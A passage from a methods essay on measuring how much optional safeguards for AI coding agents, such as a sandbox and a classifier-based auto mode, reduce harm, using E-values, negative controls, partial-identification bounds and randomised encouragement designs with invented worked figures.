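A ratio of 2, for example, has an E-value of 3.41. Anthropic's published rates of 6.3% in manual sessions and 2.4% in auto mode sessions give a ratio of 2.6 and an E-value of about 4.7. An unrecorded factor such as production access could explain the whole ratio if it were at least 4.7 times as common in the manual sessions and made serious harm at least 4.7 times as likely. If one association is weaker, the other must be stronger. In the invented explanation given earlier for the same rates, production work was only four times as common in manual sessions, but it made harm almost 13 times as likely.

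A value of 4.7 is less reassuring here than it would be in a study of disease, where few unrecorded habits raise the risk nearly fivefold. Anthropic defined serious harm by examples such as deleting rows from a production database, and an agent with access to one could easily be five times as likely to do that as an agent without. It is less clear that production work was nearly five times as common in manual sessions, but it is possible, because some engineers leave auto mode for such work. The figure therefore rules out small confounders but not production work, which is the most obvious one.

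The analyst should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to 1, because the ratio could be partly due to chance. Anthropic has not published the counts needed for this. With the invented counts used earlier, 63 harmful sessions out of 1,000 in Manual and 63 out of 2,625 in auto mode, the interval for the ratio starts at about 1.9, and the E-value drops to 3.1.

Critics object that the E-value is only the risk ratio on a different scale. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this partly true, but defends the E-value because it has a definite meaning. But two studies with the same risk ratio get the same E-value even if one adjusted for nothing and the other for everything that matters. The analyst therefore has to judge separately how strong the remaining confounders could be.

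The E-value also deals only with confounding. Even an E-value of 47 would not rule out the flagging problem described earlier, which can produce a ratio of 2.6 without any confounder.

### Outcomes the safeguard cannot affect

Researchers can also look for hidden selection by repeating the analysis on an outcome that the safeguard could not have changed, which epidemiologists call a negative control outcome. If adopters and non-adopters still differ on that outcome after adjustment, something other than the safeguard must be responsible.

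Harm before adoption, used above to find out who opts in, is a natural negative control. *How to compare instrumental variable and conventional regression analyses using negative controls* recommends the medical equivalent, which is whether the patient had the outcome before treatment. In the invented example, future adopters had 12 harmed users per 1,000 in the month before launch, and non-adopters had 8.125 after reweighting for live databases. These rates would be equal if the adjustment had removed all the bias. The difference of 3.875 is exactly the bias that remained, and subtracting it from the adjusted gap of −2.125 gives −6. With real users, the subtraction works only if the bias stays constant, but the comparison can detect a problem even if the bias changes.

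For users who adopted in their first session, the company needs an outcome from the same period. It could count accidents in projects where the developer never uses the agent. *Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to write down in advance which bias they are looking for and its expected direction. The advice matters here because each outcome can detect only the confounders that affect it. Weak passwords might reveal differences in general caution but would not show who has a live database. Failures in deployments that developers run by hand would be a bad choice, even though the agent takes no part in them, because an awkward sandbox can increase their number.

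Differences in reporting need a separate check. Suppose sandbox users receive an alert whenever the agent tries to cross the boundary. They may then check their files more often and report damage that other users never notice, which would make the sandbox seem less protective than it is. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* explains that a negative control for this problem must share the unmeasured factors that determine whether anyone records the outcome. Reports of display faults might work if they go through the same form as reports of lost files. If sandbox users also report more display faults, they may be more likely to report problems of any kind.

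Finding no difference in the control outcome does not rule out confounding. *Negative controls* warns that two opposite biases can cancel in that outcome. Rare outcomes also leave wide confidence intervals. If non-agent accidents affect 1 user in 1,000, a company with 5,000 adopters expects about five cases among them and could miss even a doubling. *Negative controls* also warns that a difference, when there is one, may come from measurement error or sample selection rather than confounding.

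### The widest range the data allow

An analyst can avoid assuming anything about selection by filling in the missing outcomes with the most extreme values possible. The economist Charles Manski derived the resulting limits in 1990, and *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) sets out the steps for outcomes that either happen or don't. Each user in the invented example therefore counts as 1 if harmed during the month and 0 if not.

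If everyone had the sandbox, the share of users harmed would be

$$E[Y_1] = 0.2 \times 0.006 + 0.8 \times E[Y_1 \mid A=0].$$

The last term is unknown, because non-adopters did not have the sandbox. It could be anything from 0, if none of them would be harmed, to 1, if all would be. So $E[Y_1]$ lies between 0.0012 and 0.8012. If nobody had the sandbox, the share would be

$$E[Y_0] = 0.8 \times 0.004375 + 0.2 \times E[Y_0 \mid A=1],$$

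which lies between 0.0035 and 0.2035 by the same reasoning. The lowest possible average effect is 0.0012 − 0.2035, or about −0.20, and the highest is 0.8012 − 0.0035, or about +0.80. The sandbox might save a fifth of all users from harm or inflict it on four fifths of them. The true average effect is −0.0023.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls such bounds informative because they exclude some values. Without data, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to +1, and the bounds halve that range. But *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) shows that their width is always exactly one. They therefore always include zero, and data from more users would not narrow them.

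The upper limit on the benefit is more useful if the company asks only about non-adopters. Each month, 4.375 per 1,000 of them are harmed, or 3,500 of the 800,000, so giving them the sandbox can prevent at most 3,500 cases a month. If switching it on for them would cost more than preventing that many cases is worth, the company can reject the idea without knowing anything about selection.

The other side of the range, where the sandbox does enormous damage, comes from allowing that the sandbox might hurt every non-adopter who was unharmed without it. Manski later proposed assuming monotone treatment response, which here means that the safeguard never harms anyone who would have been safe without it. The range for all users then shrinks to between −0.20 and 0, and the range for non-adopters shrinks to between −4.375 and 0 per 1,000. The true effect on non-adopters is −1.375 per 1,000.

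This assumption removes four fifths of the overall range, but it fixes the sign of the effect, so the analyst can't present the sign as a finding. It may also be false, because auto-allow or risk compensation could harm someone who would otherwise have been safe, even if the sandbox prevents more harm than it causes.

An assumption about who adopts can be more helpful. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) describes monotone treatment selection, which here means that adopters would on average suffer at least as much harm as non-adopters if both groups had the same setting. Adopters' rate without the sandbox is then at least 4.375 per 1,000, so the effect on them is at most the observed gap of +1.625. If the assumption also holds separately for users with and without a live database, the effect on adopters is at most the adjusted gap of −2.125. Pre-launch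 records support this, because future adopters had more harm than other users both with and without a live database. The analyst could then report that the sandbox prevents at least 2.1 cases per 1,000 adopters. For the cautious adopters in the earlier variant, the assumption has to be reversed, and the observed gap of −2.875 then means that the sandbox could have prevented at most 2.875 cases per 1,000 adopters.

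## Randomly inviting users to turn a feature on

Adjustment and bounds both leave the analyst unsure why people switched the sandbox on. A company that can run experiments can do better by randomly choosing which users to invite to turn it on, even if it is unwilling to force half its users into a sandbox or lock the other half out. Statisticians call this an encouragement design. Because the invitations are random, invited users are on average no more cautious than the others and no more likely to have a live database. Any later difference in harm between the groups comes from the invitation or from luck.

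Spotify's *Encouragement Designs and Instrumental Variables for A/B Testing* recommends this method for features that everyone can already use, because there is no group without access to compare with. Its example is a home-page banner shown to a random half of users. An optional sandbox is also available to everyone, so it has no group without access either.

### Running the experiment

1. Give every user access to the sandbox, and leave it off by default.
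2. Assign half the users at random to receive an invitation. Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein (2014), in *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments*, describe how Facebook computes such assignments from the user's ID, so that the same person always gets the same version.
3. Choose a screen for the invitation. Invited users who reach it see a short prompt with a button that turns the sandbox on, and the others see the usual screen. Log the visit in both groups.
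4. For the next month, record who has the sandbox on and who suffers a harmful event.
5. Compare all the invited users with all the uninvited ones, whatever they did about the sandbox.

Analysts are most tempted to change the last step, by dropping invited users who ignored the prompt. In an example from EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a research network on governance, 20 people do not take their assigned treatment, and they are unlikely to be typical. However, dropping users who never reached the screen is safe if the company does it in both groups, since they left before the invitation could affect them. Bakshy and colleagues recommend this because it removes noise.

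In the invented example, 4.7 per 1,000 uninvited users have a harmful event during the month, compared with 4.1 per 1,000 invited users. The difference, −0.6 per 1,000, is the effect of being invited, called the intention-to-treat effect. It is small partly because many invited users ignore the prompt and others had the sandbox on anyway. Jia (2026) points out in *The Causality Gap* that a small effect like this can mean either that a feature does little or that it works well but few people took it up.

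### From the invitation to the sandbox

To estimate the sandbox's effect from the invitation's, the analyst has to consider how different users respond. The invented example already includes always-takers and never-takers, whose choice an invitation does not change, and compliers, who have the sandbox on only if invited. There may also be defiers, who have it on only if they are not invited. For now, we assume there are none.

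A user's type cannot be identified from the logs, because they record what each user did either with an invitation or without one, but not both. Users can still be sorted into four groups by whether they were invited and whether they had the feature on. Because invitations are assigned at random, each type makes up the same share of invited users as of uninvited users.

| What the logs show (invented figures) | Share of that half | Who they are | Harmed per 1,000 |
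|---|---|---|---|
| Invited, sandbox on | 50% | Always-takers and compliers | 4.2 |
| Invited, sandbox off | 50% | Never-takers | 4.0 |
| Not invited, sandbox on | 20% | Always-takers | 6.0 |
| Not invited, sandbox off | 80% | Compliers and never-takers | 4.375 |

In both the invited and uninvited halves of this experiment, users with the sandbox on experience more harm than users with it off. Selection bias still affects that comparison, and only comparing all invited users with all uninvited users avoids it.

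Always-takers do the same thing in both halves, and so do never-takers. If the invitation affects harm only by changing whether the sandbox is on, neither group contributes anything to the difference of −0.6. All of it comes from compliers, so it equals their share of users multiplied by the sandbox's average effect on them. Their share is also visible, because uptake is always-takers plus compliers in one half and always-takers alone in the other. Write $Z$ for the invitation, $A$ for having the sandbox on and $Y$ for harm per 1,000 users. Dividing gives

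$$\text{complier effect} = \frac{E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]}{E[A \mid Z=1] - E[A \mid Z=0]} = \frac{4.1 - 4.7}{0.5 - 0.2} = -2.0.$$

The table also gives the two rates behind this figure. Among uninvited users with the sandbox off, five eighths are never-takers, who have a rate of 4. The whole group averages 4.375, so the compliers, who make up the other three eighths, must have a rate of 5. The same calculation for invited users with the sandbox on gives compliers a rate of 3. The sandbox therefore lowers the compliers' rate from 5 to 3, which matches the table that set up the example.

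### What must be true of the product

Random assignment is the only assumption the company can ensure by design, though a bug can undermine it. For example, if the invitation fails to load on older versions of the agent, the analyst must still count those users as invited to keep the comparison random.

The invitation has to increase uptake, which telemetry can confirm. The estimate also depends on how "on" is defined. If it means "on at the end of the month", someone who accepted the invitation and turned the sandbox off after three weeks counts as a non-user, despite three weeks of protection. Counting anyone who used it at all fixes this, but the invitation may also persuade people who already sandbox half their sessions to sandbox all of them. They then experience less harm with no change in their recorded status, and the formula wrongly includes that reduction in the effect on compliers.

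The formula also assumes that there are no defiers, which is known as monotonicity. Spotify considers this plausible in many settings but admits that it is usually easy to invent a story with defiers. For example, a prompt that explains a sandbox's limits on network access might put off someone who was about to turn the sandbox on. Even a few defiers can matter if the feature affects them strongly. Suppose, in a variant of the invented example, that 32% of users are compliers with an effect of −2 and 2% are defiers with an effect of −6. Uptake still rises by 30 points, but the estimate shrinks from −2.0 to about −1.7.

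For this method to work, inviting one user must not change another user's harm. This condition fails when developers share a repository, and Airbnb's experience with teams, described below, shows how to handle that case.

The remaining assumption is that the invitation affects harm only through use of the sandbox. Economists call this the exclusion restriction. A random factor that satisfies it and changes uptake is an instrument. Spotify says this assumption is often the biggest issue in defending an estimate based on an instrument. It is harder to defend for safety features than for a music app.

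### Why the answer is neither −6 nor −2.3

The sandbox's effect on the people who had already chosen it is −6, and its average effect over all users is −2.3. The experiment gives −2.0, and more data would not move that estimate towards either of the other figures. This is because always-takers have the sandbox on in both halves and never-takers have it off in both, so the experiment provides no data on always-takers without the sandbox or never-takers with it.

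Random invitations at least let researchers describe the compliers as a group. In the invented example, 14% of users have a live database. If uptake among them is 43% without an invitation and 75% with one, a rise of 32 points, they account for 0.14 × 32 = 4.5 points of the 30-point overall rise in uptake, so 15% of compliers have a live database. The figure is 30% for always-takers and 7% for never-takers. Compliers therefore have less to lose than always-takers and more than never-takers, which fits the middling size of the feature's effect on them.

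Published advice sometimes treats compliers as if they were all adopters. Jia describes the complier effect as the effect on users who actually adopt, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes compliers as those who actually used the AI system. Both descriptions are right only if nobody can get the feature without an invitation. Here, invited adopters include always-takers as well as compliers, and the average effect across both groups is −3.6, compared with −2 for compliers alone. Spotify suggests calculating a feature's total impact by multiplying the complier effect by the share of people using it. With half of all users in the sandbox, that gives −1.0 per 1,000, but the actual total, counting always-takers and compliers separately, is 0.2 × (−6) + 0.3 × (−2) = −1.8.

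Who counts as a complier also depends on the prompt. Spotify notes that the same person may be a complier in one experiment and a never-taker in a closely related one. Whether the complier effect is useful therefore depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to send this prompt to everybody needs only the effect of sending it, −0.6. The complier effect, −2.0, helps the company judge whether the sandbox is worth improving for people it can persuade, but is a poor guide to the effect on people it would reach only by changing the default, which is a much stronger push. The guidelines for AI trials sensibly ask researchers to report both numbers.

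### When the warning does the work

A prompt that says "Agents can delete your files. Turn on the sandbox?" contains a warning as well as an offer. Some people will decline the offer but start reading commands before approving them. Suppose this lowers the never-takers' rate from 4 to 3.8 and affects nobody else. The invited group's rate falls from 4.1 to 4.0, and the intention-to-treat effect becomes −0.7. Dividing by 0.3 gives an estimated sandbox effect of −2.33, which wrongly includes the accidents that careful reading prevented.

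The analyst cannot see this. The logs show a figure of 3.8 for invited never-takers, but uninvited never-takers are mixed in with compliers, so the analyst cannot isolate their figure of 4 for comparison.

Estimates based on random invitations can be badly wrong, as a medical example shows. *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 2000) reanalysed an experiment in which a computer reminded randomly chosen doctors to offer flu shots. Among 2,893 patients in the 1980 season, the reminder raised vaccination from 19% to 31%, and hospital admissions for respiratory problems were 7.8% with the reminder and 9.2% without. Under the usual assumptions, vaccination cut the risk of admission from 12.1% to 3.9% among compliers (patients who would get the shot only if their doctor was reminded), which is an implausibly large effect for a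 flu shot.

The researchers then allowed for the possibility that the reminder affected patients who would have had the shot anyway. The reminder's estimated benefit to those patients was 5.3 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for compliers, even though it hadn't changed whether those patients were vaccinated. Perhaps the doctors also gave other advice, or gave the shot earlier. Both estimates are very uncertain and depend on a statistical model to separate groups that nobody can observe separately. They remove most of the reason for thinking this experiment showed that the vaccine worked, though they don't show that it failed.

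Always-takers could respond to a sandbox prompt similarly, by tightening the list of network addresses that the agent may contact. The company can avoid most of that by leaving out anyone who already has the sandbox on. Never-takers are harder to deal with, because they have to see the offer before they can decline it. The company also can't keep users from knowing which group they are in, as a drug trial does with a dummy pill. Hirano and colleagues note that such blinding is typically impossible in encouragement designs.

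The error can also run the other way, if a prompt about lost files leads people to report more of the damage that occurs.

Low uptake magnifies all of these errors because the formula divides the whole difference in harm, including the invitation's direct effect, by the rise in uptake. *Profiled Anderson–Rubin Test* (Lee, 2026) derives the range of possible effects when an analyst knows only a limit on the size of the direct effect. With one instrument, the true effect differs from the estimate by at most that limit divided by the rise in uptake. If the company is confident that the warning changes average harm by no more than 0.1 per 1,000 users, the range around −2.33 is −2.67 to −2.0, before allowing for chance. If uptake rose by only 5 points, the same limit would extend the range by 2 in each direction, as much as the whole effect.

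### Choosing the words

The best evidence on inviting people to use an optional safeguard comes from Facebook. In *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale*, Golla, Ho and colleagues tested prompts for two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. They showed nine combinations of headline and text to 697,212 American users who did not have it on. Everyone saw some prompt, and the study measured whether people clicked to enable the feature, not whether it protected their accounts.

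The most effective headline was "You can increase your protection against account hacking", which raised the odds of a click by 33% over a neutral one. It is also the riskiest for estimating an effect, because someone who reads about hacking may choose a better password and still decline the offer. Explaining how the feature works raised the odds by 28% without dwelling on the danger. For a sandbox, the equivalent would be "Commands can change files only in your project folder". Adding the user's first name raised clicks by 26%, and there is no obvious reason it would make anybody more careful. A prompt that blocked the screen raised them by 22%, but Spotify warns that intrusive encouragement is more likely to change behaviour in other ways.

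A company that wants to keep the warning can show it to both groups. Half the users see the text with a one-click button, and the other half see the same text with a link to instructions for setting up the sandbox by hand. The text should affect people's caution equally in both halves, so the difference in harm between them comes from the button. Suppose that the link raises uptake by 10 points and the button by 30, that the sandbox reduces harm by 2 per 1,000 for everyone persuaded to use it, and that the warning alone prevents 0.1 per 1,000 in each half. Compared with users who saw nothing, harm changes by −0.3 per 1,000 with the link and −0.7 with the button. Dividing the difference, −0.4, by the 20-point difference in uptake gives −2.0 per 1,000, which matches the sandbox's assumed effect.

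This works less well if people who fail to finish the manual setup take other precautions out of frustration. The difference in uptake between the groups is also 20 percentage points instead of 30, which makes the estimate noisier. A placebo prompt about something harmless, such as a new colour theme, keeps the 30-point difference but cancels only the effect of the interruption.

If the estimated effect per person persuaded is much larger with an alarming prompt than with a neutral one, the alarm itself may be preventing harm. The alarming prompt may also have persuaded different people, so the difference is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a direct effect. Companies can also vary the strength of encouragement more finely. Bakshy and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment on whether getting more comments makes people use the site more. Each user was assigned a random probability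 that friends would see the comment box under their posts collapsed. A higher probability discouraged comments more.

### How many users it takes

Suppose an invitation raises the share of users with the feature on by 30 percentage points. The difference in harm between the groups is then only 30% as large as it would be if the experiment set the feature for everyone, while the random variation in harm is about the same. The sample needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so the experiment needs 1 ÷ 0.3², or about 11 times as many users. If the rise is only 5 points, it needs 400 times as many. The variance formula in *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (Angrist and Kolesár, 2021) has the same squared term in its denominator.

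| Rise in uptake | Sample relative to full compliance | Users per group in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 11 times | 190,000 |
| 5 points | 400 times | 7.3 million |
| 1 point | 10,000 times | 180 million |

The last column gives the numbers needed in each row for an 80% chance of detecting a complier effect of −2 per 1,000 at the 5% significance level.

The bottom row is included because of Facebook's results. About 1% of users clicked when shown the neutral headline and text, and the best combination probably drew only about 2%. Developers who see a new sandbox with a one-click button might well be easier to persuade than Facebook's sample, who had held their accounts for a median of 11 years and may have declined the feature before. Still, the 30 points in the invented example are optimistic for a single prompt. To reach that, a company would probably need to require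 every user to choose during setup.

Leaving out people who already have the sandbox on also raises the share of compliers from 30% to 37.5%, which reduces the number of users needed per group from 190,000 to about 110,000. Facebook's experiments likewise included only users without two-factor authentication. Running the experiment for six months would cut the number needed to roughly a sixth if the gap in uptake lasts and different users are harmed each month. The gap might well last, since 95% of Facebook's participants who enabled the feature still had it on after 90 days.

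An experiment that measured a more common outcome, such as the agent changing files outside the project, would need far fewer users. The analyst would then have to argue separately that fewer such changes mean less serious damage.

### Weak encouragement

An invitation that barely changes uptake is a weak instrument. If the true rise in uptake is close to zero, chance can make the measured rise several times too large or too small, or even reverse its sign, and the estimate of the feature's effect changes with it. Many textbooks recommend checking that an F statistic is at least 10. With one invitation, F is the square of the ratio of the measured rise to its standard error. *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference* (2025), a survey of methods that use genes as instruments, traces the rule to a 1997 paper by Staiger and Stock.

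The rule is a poor guide for a study of rare harm, because a high F statistic shows only that the company has measured uptake well. With 10,000 users in each group and uptake rising from 20% to 25%, F is about 72, well above the threshold. But the 95% confidence interval for the complier effect extends about 38 per 1,000 on either side of the estimate, far more than the true effect of −2 per 1,000.

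Angrist and Kolesár also object to discarding results with a low F, because that keeps the experiments in which chance exaggerated the uptake and so makes the bias worse. With a single instrument, they recommend checking only that uptake moved in the expected direction. They argue that ordinary confidence intervals then rarely mislead, because a weak instrument also widens the interval. The intervals can mislead if the correlation between the unexplained parts of adoption and outcome is above about 0.76. In the three well-known studies they examined, this correlation was never above 0.47. For harm that affects fewer than 1 user in 200, it could hardly exceed 0.1, so misleading intervals are a minor worry for agent safeguards as long as the data include enough harmful events.

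Analysts who want more protection can use an Anderson–Rubin interval. For each possible effect, they subtract that effect from the harm of everyone with the sandbox on, and keep the value if the invited and uninvited groups then have similar levels of harm. When uptake hardly differs between the groups, almost any value passes. *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (2025) notes that the interval can be unbounded, which is the right result if nobody noticed the invitation. Lee's method extends the test to invitations that may affect harm directly.

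### Teams, and more than two modes

Many Airbnb hosts manage listings together and can affect each other, so the company randomises whole networks of co-hosts. Kala and Wong describe this design in *Experimental Design for Product Launches with Collaborative User Networks*. Everyone in an invited network sees prompts to turn the feature on, and no one else does. Hosts in the control group can still opt in at launch, so the analysts use the network's assignment as the instrument. Kala and Wong estimate that randomising individual hosts had hidden about 25% of the true effect, because people in the control group worked alongside people with the feature.

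Randomising groups usually makes estimates less precise, since members of a team tend to have similar outcomes. At Airbnb, the variance was 1 to 1.5 times as large as with individual assignment. Kala and Wong calculate that at 1.5 times, randomising networks still detects effects at least as well if individual assignment would understate the effect by more than 18%. Similarly, an experiment that randomised individual developers would probably understate the sandbox's effect in coding teams that share a repository. Kala and Wong report neither uptake nor a complier effect for any launch, and Spotify gives no results from any particular experiment, so both accounts are better evidence that companies find the design practical than of how well it performs.

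Estimating the effect is also harder when an agent has several approval modes, because a user who bypasses all checks might respond to the sandbox prompt by choosing auto mode instead. The records would then show a never-taker whose harm had fallen. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) discusses when analysts can rule this out. They plausibly can if the invitation makes one option more attractive without changing how people rank the others, so that each user either accepts the offer or keeps their current mode. A button that only turns on the sandbox comes closer to this than a prompt that opens the whole settings page. The company can also check whether invited users changed approval mode more often than uninvited ones.

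Inviting users to the best mode may not give the best results, because some of them may end up in a worse one. *Adaptive Experimentation When You Can't Experiment* (Zhao, Jun and colleagues, 2024) simulates a service with six membership levels. The first level would have the best outcome if everyone joined it, but encouraging people towards the sixth gives better results, because some of those encouraged towards the first end up in the second, which is the worst. Similarly, inviting users to turn on manual approval might do badly if many of them tire of the prompts and bypass every check, even if manual approval is safer for those who keep using it.

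### Inviting people towards or away from protection

Randomly inviting users to turn on a safeguard leaves everyone's access unchanged, and invited users can refuse. Researchers have studied flu vaccines this way because withholding a recommended vaccine from at-risk patients would be hard to defend.

In the version of the hypothetical experiment with 110,000 users per group, an invitation would have prevented harmful events for about 83 uninvited users during the month. The company should therefore keep the experiment as short as the sample size allows and then invite everyone. Similarly, after Facebook found the best of its nine messages, it showed that message to users who had seen a weaker one and had not enabled the feature.

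An invitation to loosen a safeguard needs a much stronger justification than an invitation to tighten one, because some people who accept will suffer harm they would otherwise have avoided. An invitation to use auto mode could tighten or loosen protection, depending on which mode the user would otherwise run. A company could limit the experiment to users who bypass all checks. It would then learn nothing about careful reviewers, but it would not put their files at risk.

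### No published trial for agents yet

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have randomly invited users to turn on a safeguard in an AI agent. Research on who adopts agents is observational. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) tracks week by week which Microsoft engineers first tried a new agent and which kept using it. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) studies Claude Code users on GitHub. It passes a test with fake adoption dates and gets the same estimates after adding controls, but it acknowledges that it lacks a source of variation in adoption unrelated to the developers' choices.

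The most similar experiment tested an AI assistant for human customer service staff at the online retailer Alibaba. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that the company randomised who had access, and the researchers used access as an instrument for use. Staff with access used the assistant's suggestions in only about 22% of chats, so it mattered there too that offering a tool is different from using it. But staff without access could not opt in, and the tool was not a safety feature.

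A company that already prompts its users to turn on a sandbox could run the missing experiment by withholding the prompt from a random half of them. Recording harm would probably be harder, because ordinary telemetry has no field for it.

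## Looking for existing sources of chance variation in use

If a company never randomised an invitation, the analyst may find in its records another factor that changed use of the safeguard by chance. Perhaps the sandbox did not run on some computers, or an old product test happened to raise uptake. Like a random invitation, such a factor can serve as an instrument if it changes use of the safeguard (relevance) and affects harm only through that use (exclusion). Unless the company assigned the factor at random, the analyst must also argue that the users it affects are no riskier or safer than the rest (independence).

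### Whether the operating system supports the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox runs on macOS, Linux and WSL2, a Linux environment inside Windows. According to Anthropic, commands run without it on Windows itself. If developers' operating systems were unrelated to their risk, comparing users with and without sandbox support could be used to estimate the sandbox's effect. In the invented example, 20% of users turn the sandbox on unprompted, and 4.7 per 1,000 users suffer harm. Where the sandbox cannot run, the rate would be 5.9. Missing support changes the setting only for people who would have chosen the sandbox, so dividing the difference of −1.2 by 0.2 gives the effect on adopters, −6 per 1,000.

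The estimate is most likely to fail because users' operating system is correlated with the kind of work they do. If Windows users' tasks were a little safer, so that their rate was 4.9 instead of 5.9, the estimate would shrink from −6 to −1, because dividing by 0.2 multiplies any difference in underlying risk by five.

Comparing Linux users on different versions of Ubuntu may help. On 24.04 and later, a default security policy blocks a component that the sandbox needs until the user adds an exception. Developers on older and newer versions probably differ less in their work than Windows and Mac developers do. But developers with the most to lose may add the exception, so the estimate would not cover them.

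The operating system can also change how people approve commands. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that OpenAI's agent had no Windows sandbox in September 2025. Windows users had to approve nearly every command or choose Full Access, which runs everything without asking. Comparing them with Mac users would compare the sandbox with a mixture of these two alternatives. That could show how much the missing sandbox harmed Windows users overall, but not how much harm the sandbox prevents when approval stays the same.

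OpenAI has since built a Windows sandbox, whose design InfoQ (2026) described in June. An analyst could therefore use difference-in-differences, with Mac and Linux users as the comparison group for Windows users. On Windows, however, "sandbox on" can refer to either of two versions. Programs could easily get around the network limits in the first version. The second enforces them with firewall rules but needs administrator permission at setup, so OpenAI keeps the first as a fallback. Employees without administrator rights may therefore have weaker protection under the same label.

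### Whether the model supports auto mode

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, auto mode worked with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 at launch. Older models still don't support it, and sessions that use them start in Manual instead. Model support therefore has a large effect on use, but it almost certainly violates the exclusion restriction, because a newer model may make fewer dangerous mistakes in any mode.

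An analyst can use the version history to hold the model fixed. On cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic made auto mode the default from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, but supported it with the model Haiku 5.5 only from version 2.1.293. A developer using Haiku 5.5 there could move from Manual to auto mode just by updating. People who update promptly may be unusual, and an update may bring other changes. The analyst can check for both problems among developers on the same platforms whose models already supported auto mode. If neither problem is present, the harm these developers experience should not change at version 2.1.293.

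Temporary switch-offs may be a better source of chance variation. Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its servers, and sessions that would have used it start in Manual instead. A developer who happens to open a session during a switch-off has not chosen to be more careful. The comparison is most likely to fail because of the reason for the switch-off, since a fault in the model could both prompt it and cause harm. The server can also reject auto mode for a particular account, and the analyst should exclude those cases because they may depend on the user.

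### An administrator's setting for the whole organisation

When an administrator turns the sandbox on for every developer, its use no longer depends on each developer's caution. It still depends on the administrator's caution, and careful administrators tend to add other controls. Anthropic's sample configuration for requiring the sandbox also stops the agent from retrying failed commands outside it, and administrators can restrict network addresses and access to passwords. Suppose these extra controls prevent harm to 1 more user per 1,000 in the invented example, where a mandate raises use by 80 percentage points. The estimate then overstates the sandbox's effect by 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 per 1,000, which makes it almost double the true figure of −1.375 for users who would not have chosen the sandbox.

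The settings file shows some of these additions, so the analyst can restrict the comparison to organisations that changed only the sandbox. The file won't show better backups or stricter rules about production access.

A mandate can also remove people from the data. With the sample configuration, Claude Code does not start on native Windows. If developers on native Windows stop using it as a result, they will be missing from the logs only in organisations with a mandate. An organisation with 2,000 developers also provides only one administrator's decision, so the effective sample size is much closer to the number of organisations than to the number of users.

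### A charge for the safeguard's extra tokens

Auto mode's classifier uses tokens, the units of text that AI companies use to measure usage. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier's tokens on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, a week before it began to make auto mode the default. For the time being, Enterprise customers continued to pay for them. In principle, an analyst could compare the two groups during that week.

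This comparison is most likely to fail the relevance condition. Anthropic describes the overhead as a small number of tokens per tool call, so probably few people changed mode to save them. The hypothetical invitation experiment needed 180 million users per group when uptake rose by only 1 point, and this comparison would have only a week of data.

The exclusion restriction is doubtful as well. Users could spend the saved tokens on more agent work, which creates more chances for harm. The same announcement reported that human testers had missed most of the dangerous commands, which might have made some readers more careful in Manual. Enterprise customers could read it too, so comparing the two groups removes this effect only if both reacted alike.

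### Past product experiments

Old product tests are the most promising source because the company randomised them, though for another purpose. For example, a test of a new setup screen might have raised sandbox use as a side effect. Random assignment makes the screen a user saw independent of the user's existing risk of harm. The most likely problem is that the test also changed something else that affects harm, such as the number of permission prompts.

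Friedberg, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments*, used this method at LinkedIn to estimate how much an item's position on the page affects people's response to it. Usage data alone cannot show this effect because LinkedIn puts the most relevant items at the top. Shuffling items at random would have reduced revenue, but routine tests were already introducing at least 50 variations a year in the ranking of advertisements.

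Many of those tests changed advertisements' positions by changing LinkedIn's predictions of their relevance, but the researchers needed those predictions to stay stable so they could use them as a control. They therefore chose a test of an automatic bidding method, which changed positions but not the predictions. For "People You May Know", a page of suggested contacts, they used tests of other parts of the ranking, such as the prediction of whether the suggested person would accept an invitation.

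Moving a suggested contact up one place raised the chance of an invitation by an estimated 3.8 percentage points, or 6.3 points after adjusting for the tests also having changed how many suggestions people saw in a session. An ordinary regression gave 0.5 points. Because that one adjustment raised the estimate by two thirds, exclusion was a real concern even in carefully chosen tests.

Among the 30 most-viewed advertising campaigns, the bidding test moved 47% up the page and 10% down, and had no detectable effect on the other 43%. The researchers analysed each campaign separately. Pooling campaigns that moved in opposite directions would have caused the same problem as defiers. The reported results cover the five campaigns with the clearest movement, so they may not apply to the rest.

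An agent company that searches its old tests for ones that changed sandbox use could easily mistake chance results for real effects. If it had 50 tests and none affected sandbox use, two or three would still show a statistically significant change at the 5% level. It can guard against this by choosing tests based on what they changed on the screen, or by using half the users to find promising tests and the other half to estimate the effect.

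### Randomised access to a coding assistant

Companies sometimes randomise access to a tool for business reasons, and researchers can use the results later. For example, three companies randomised which developers could use GitHub Copilot, or when they got access, and Cui and colleagues used this access as the instrument for actual use.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Unnamed manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
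| Developers analysed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 |
| Access | Half, for eight months | 61%, for five months | Everyone, on random dates over about six weeks |
| Encouragement | Emails | Emails, training and nudges from managers | None beyond the invitation |
| Effect of use on completed tasks (standard error) | +27% (13) | +18% (19) | +54% (43) |

At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks. More than five months later, two reminders raised this to 42.5%, but the control group also received access soon afterwards. Uptake at Accenture levelled off at just over 60%. Weeks when the groups' use hardly differed add noise but little information, so the researchers gave more weight to weeks when it differed a lot.

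The pooled estimate of 26% has a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. Without the weighting, the estimate is 19% and the interval includes zero.

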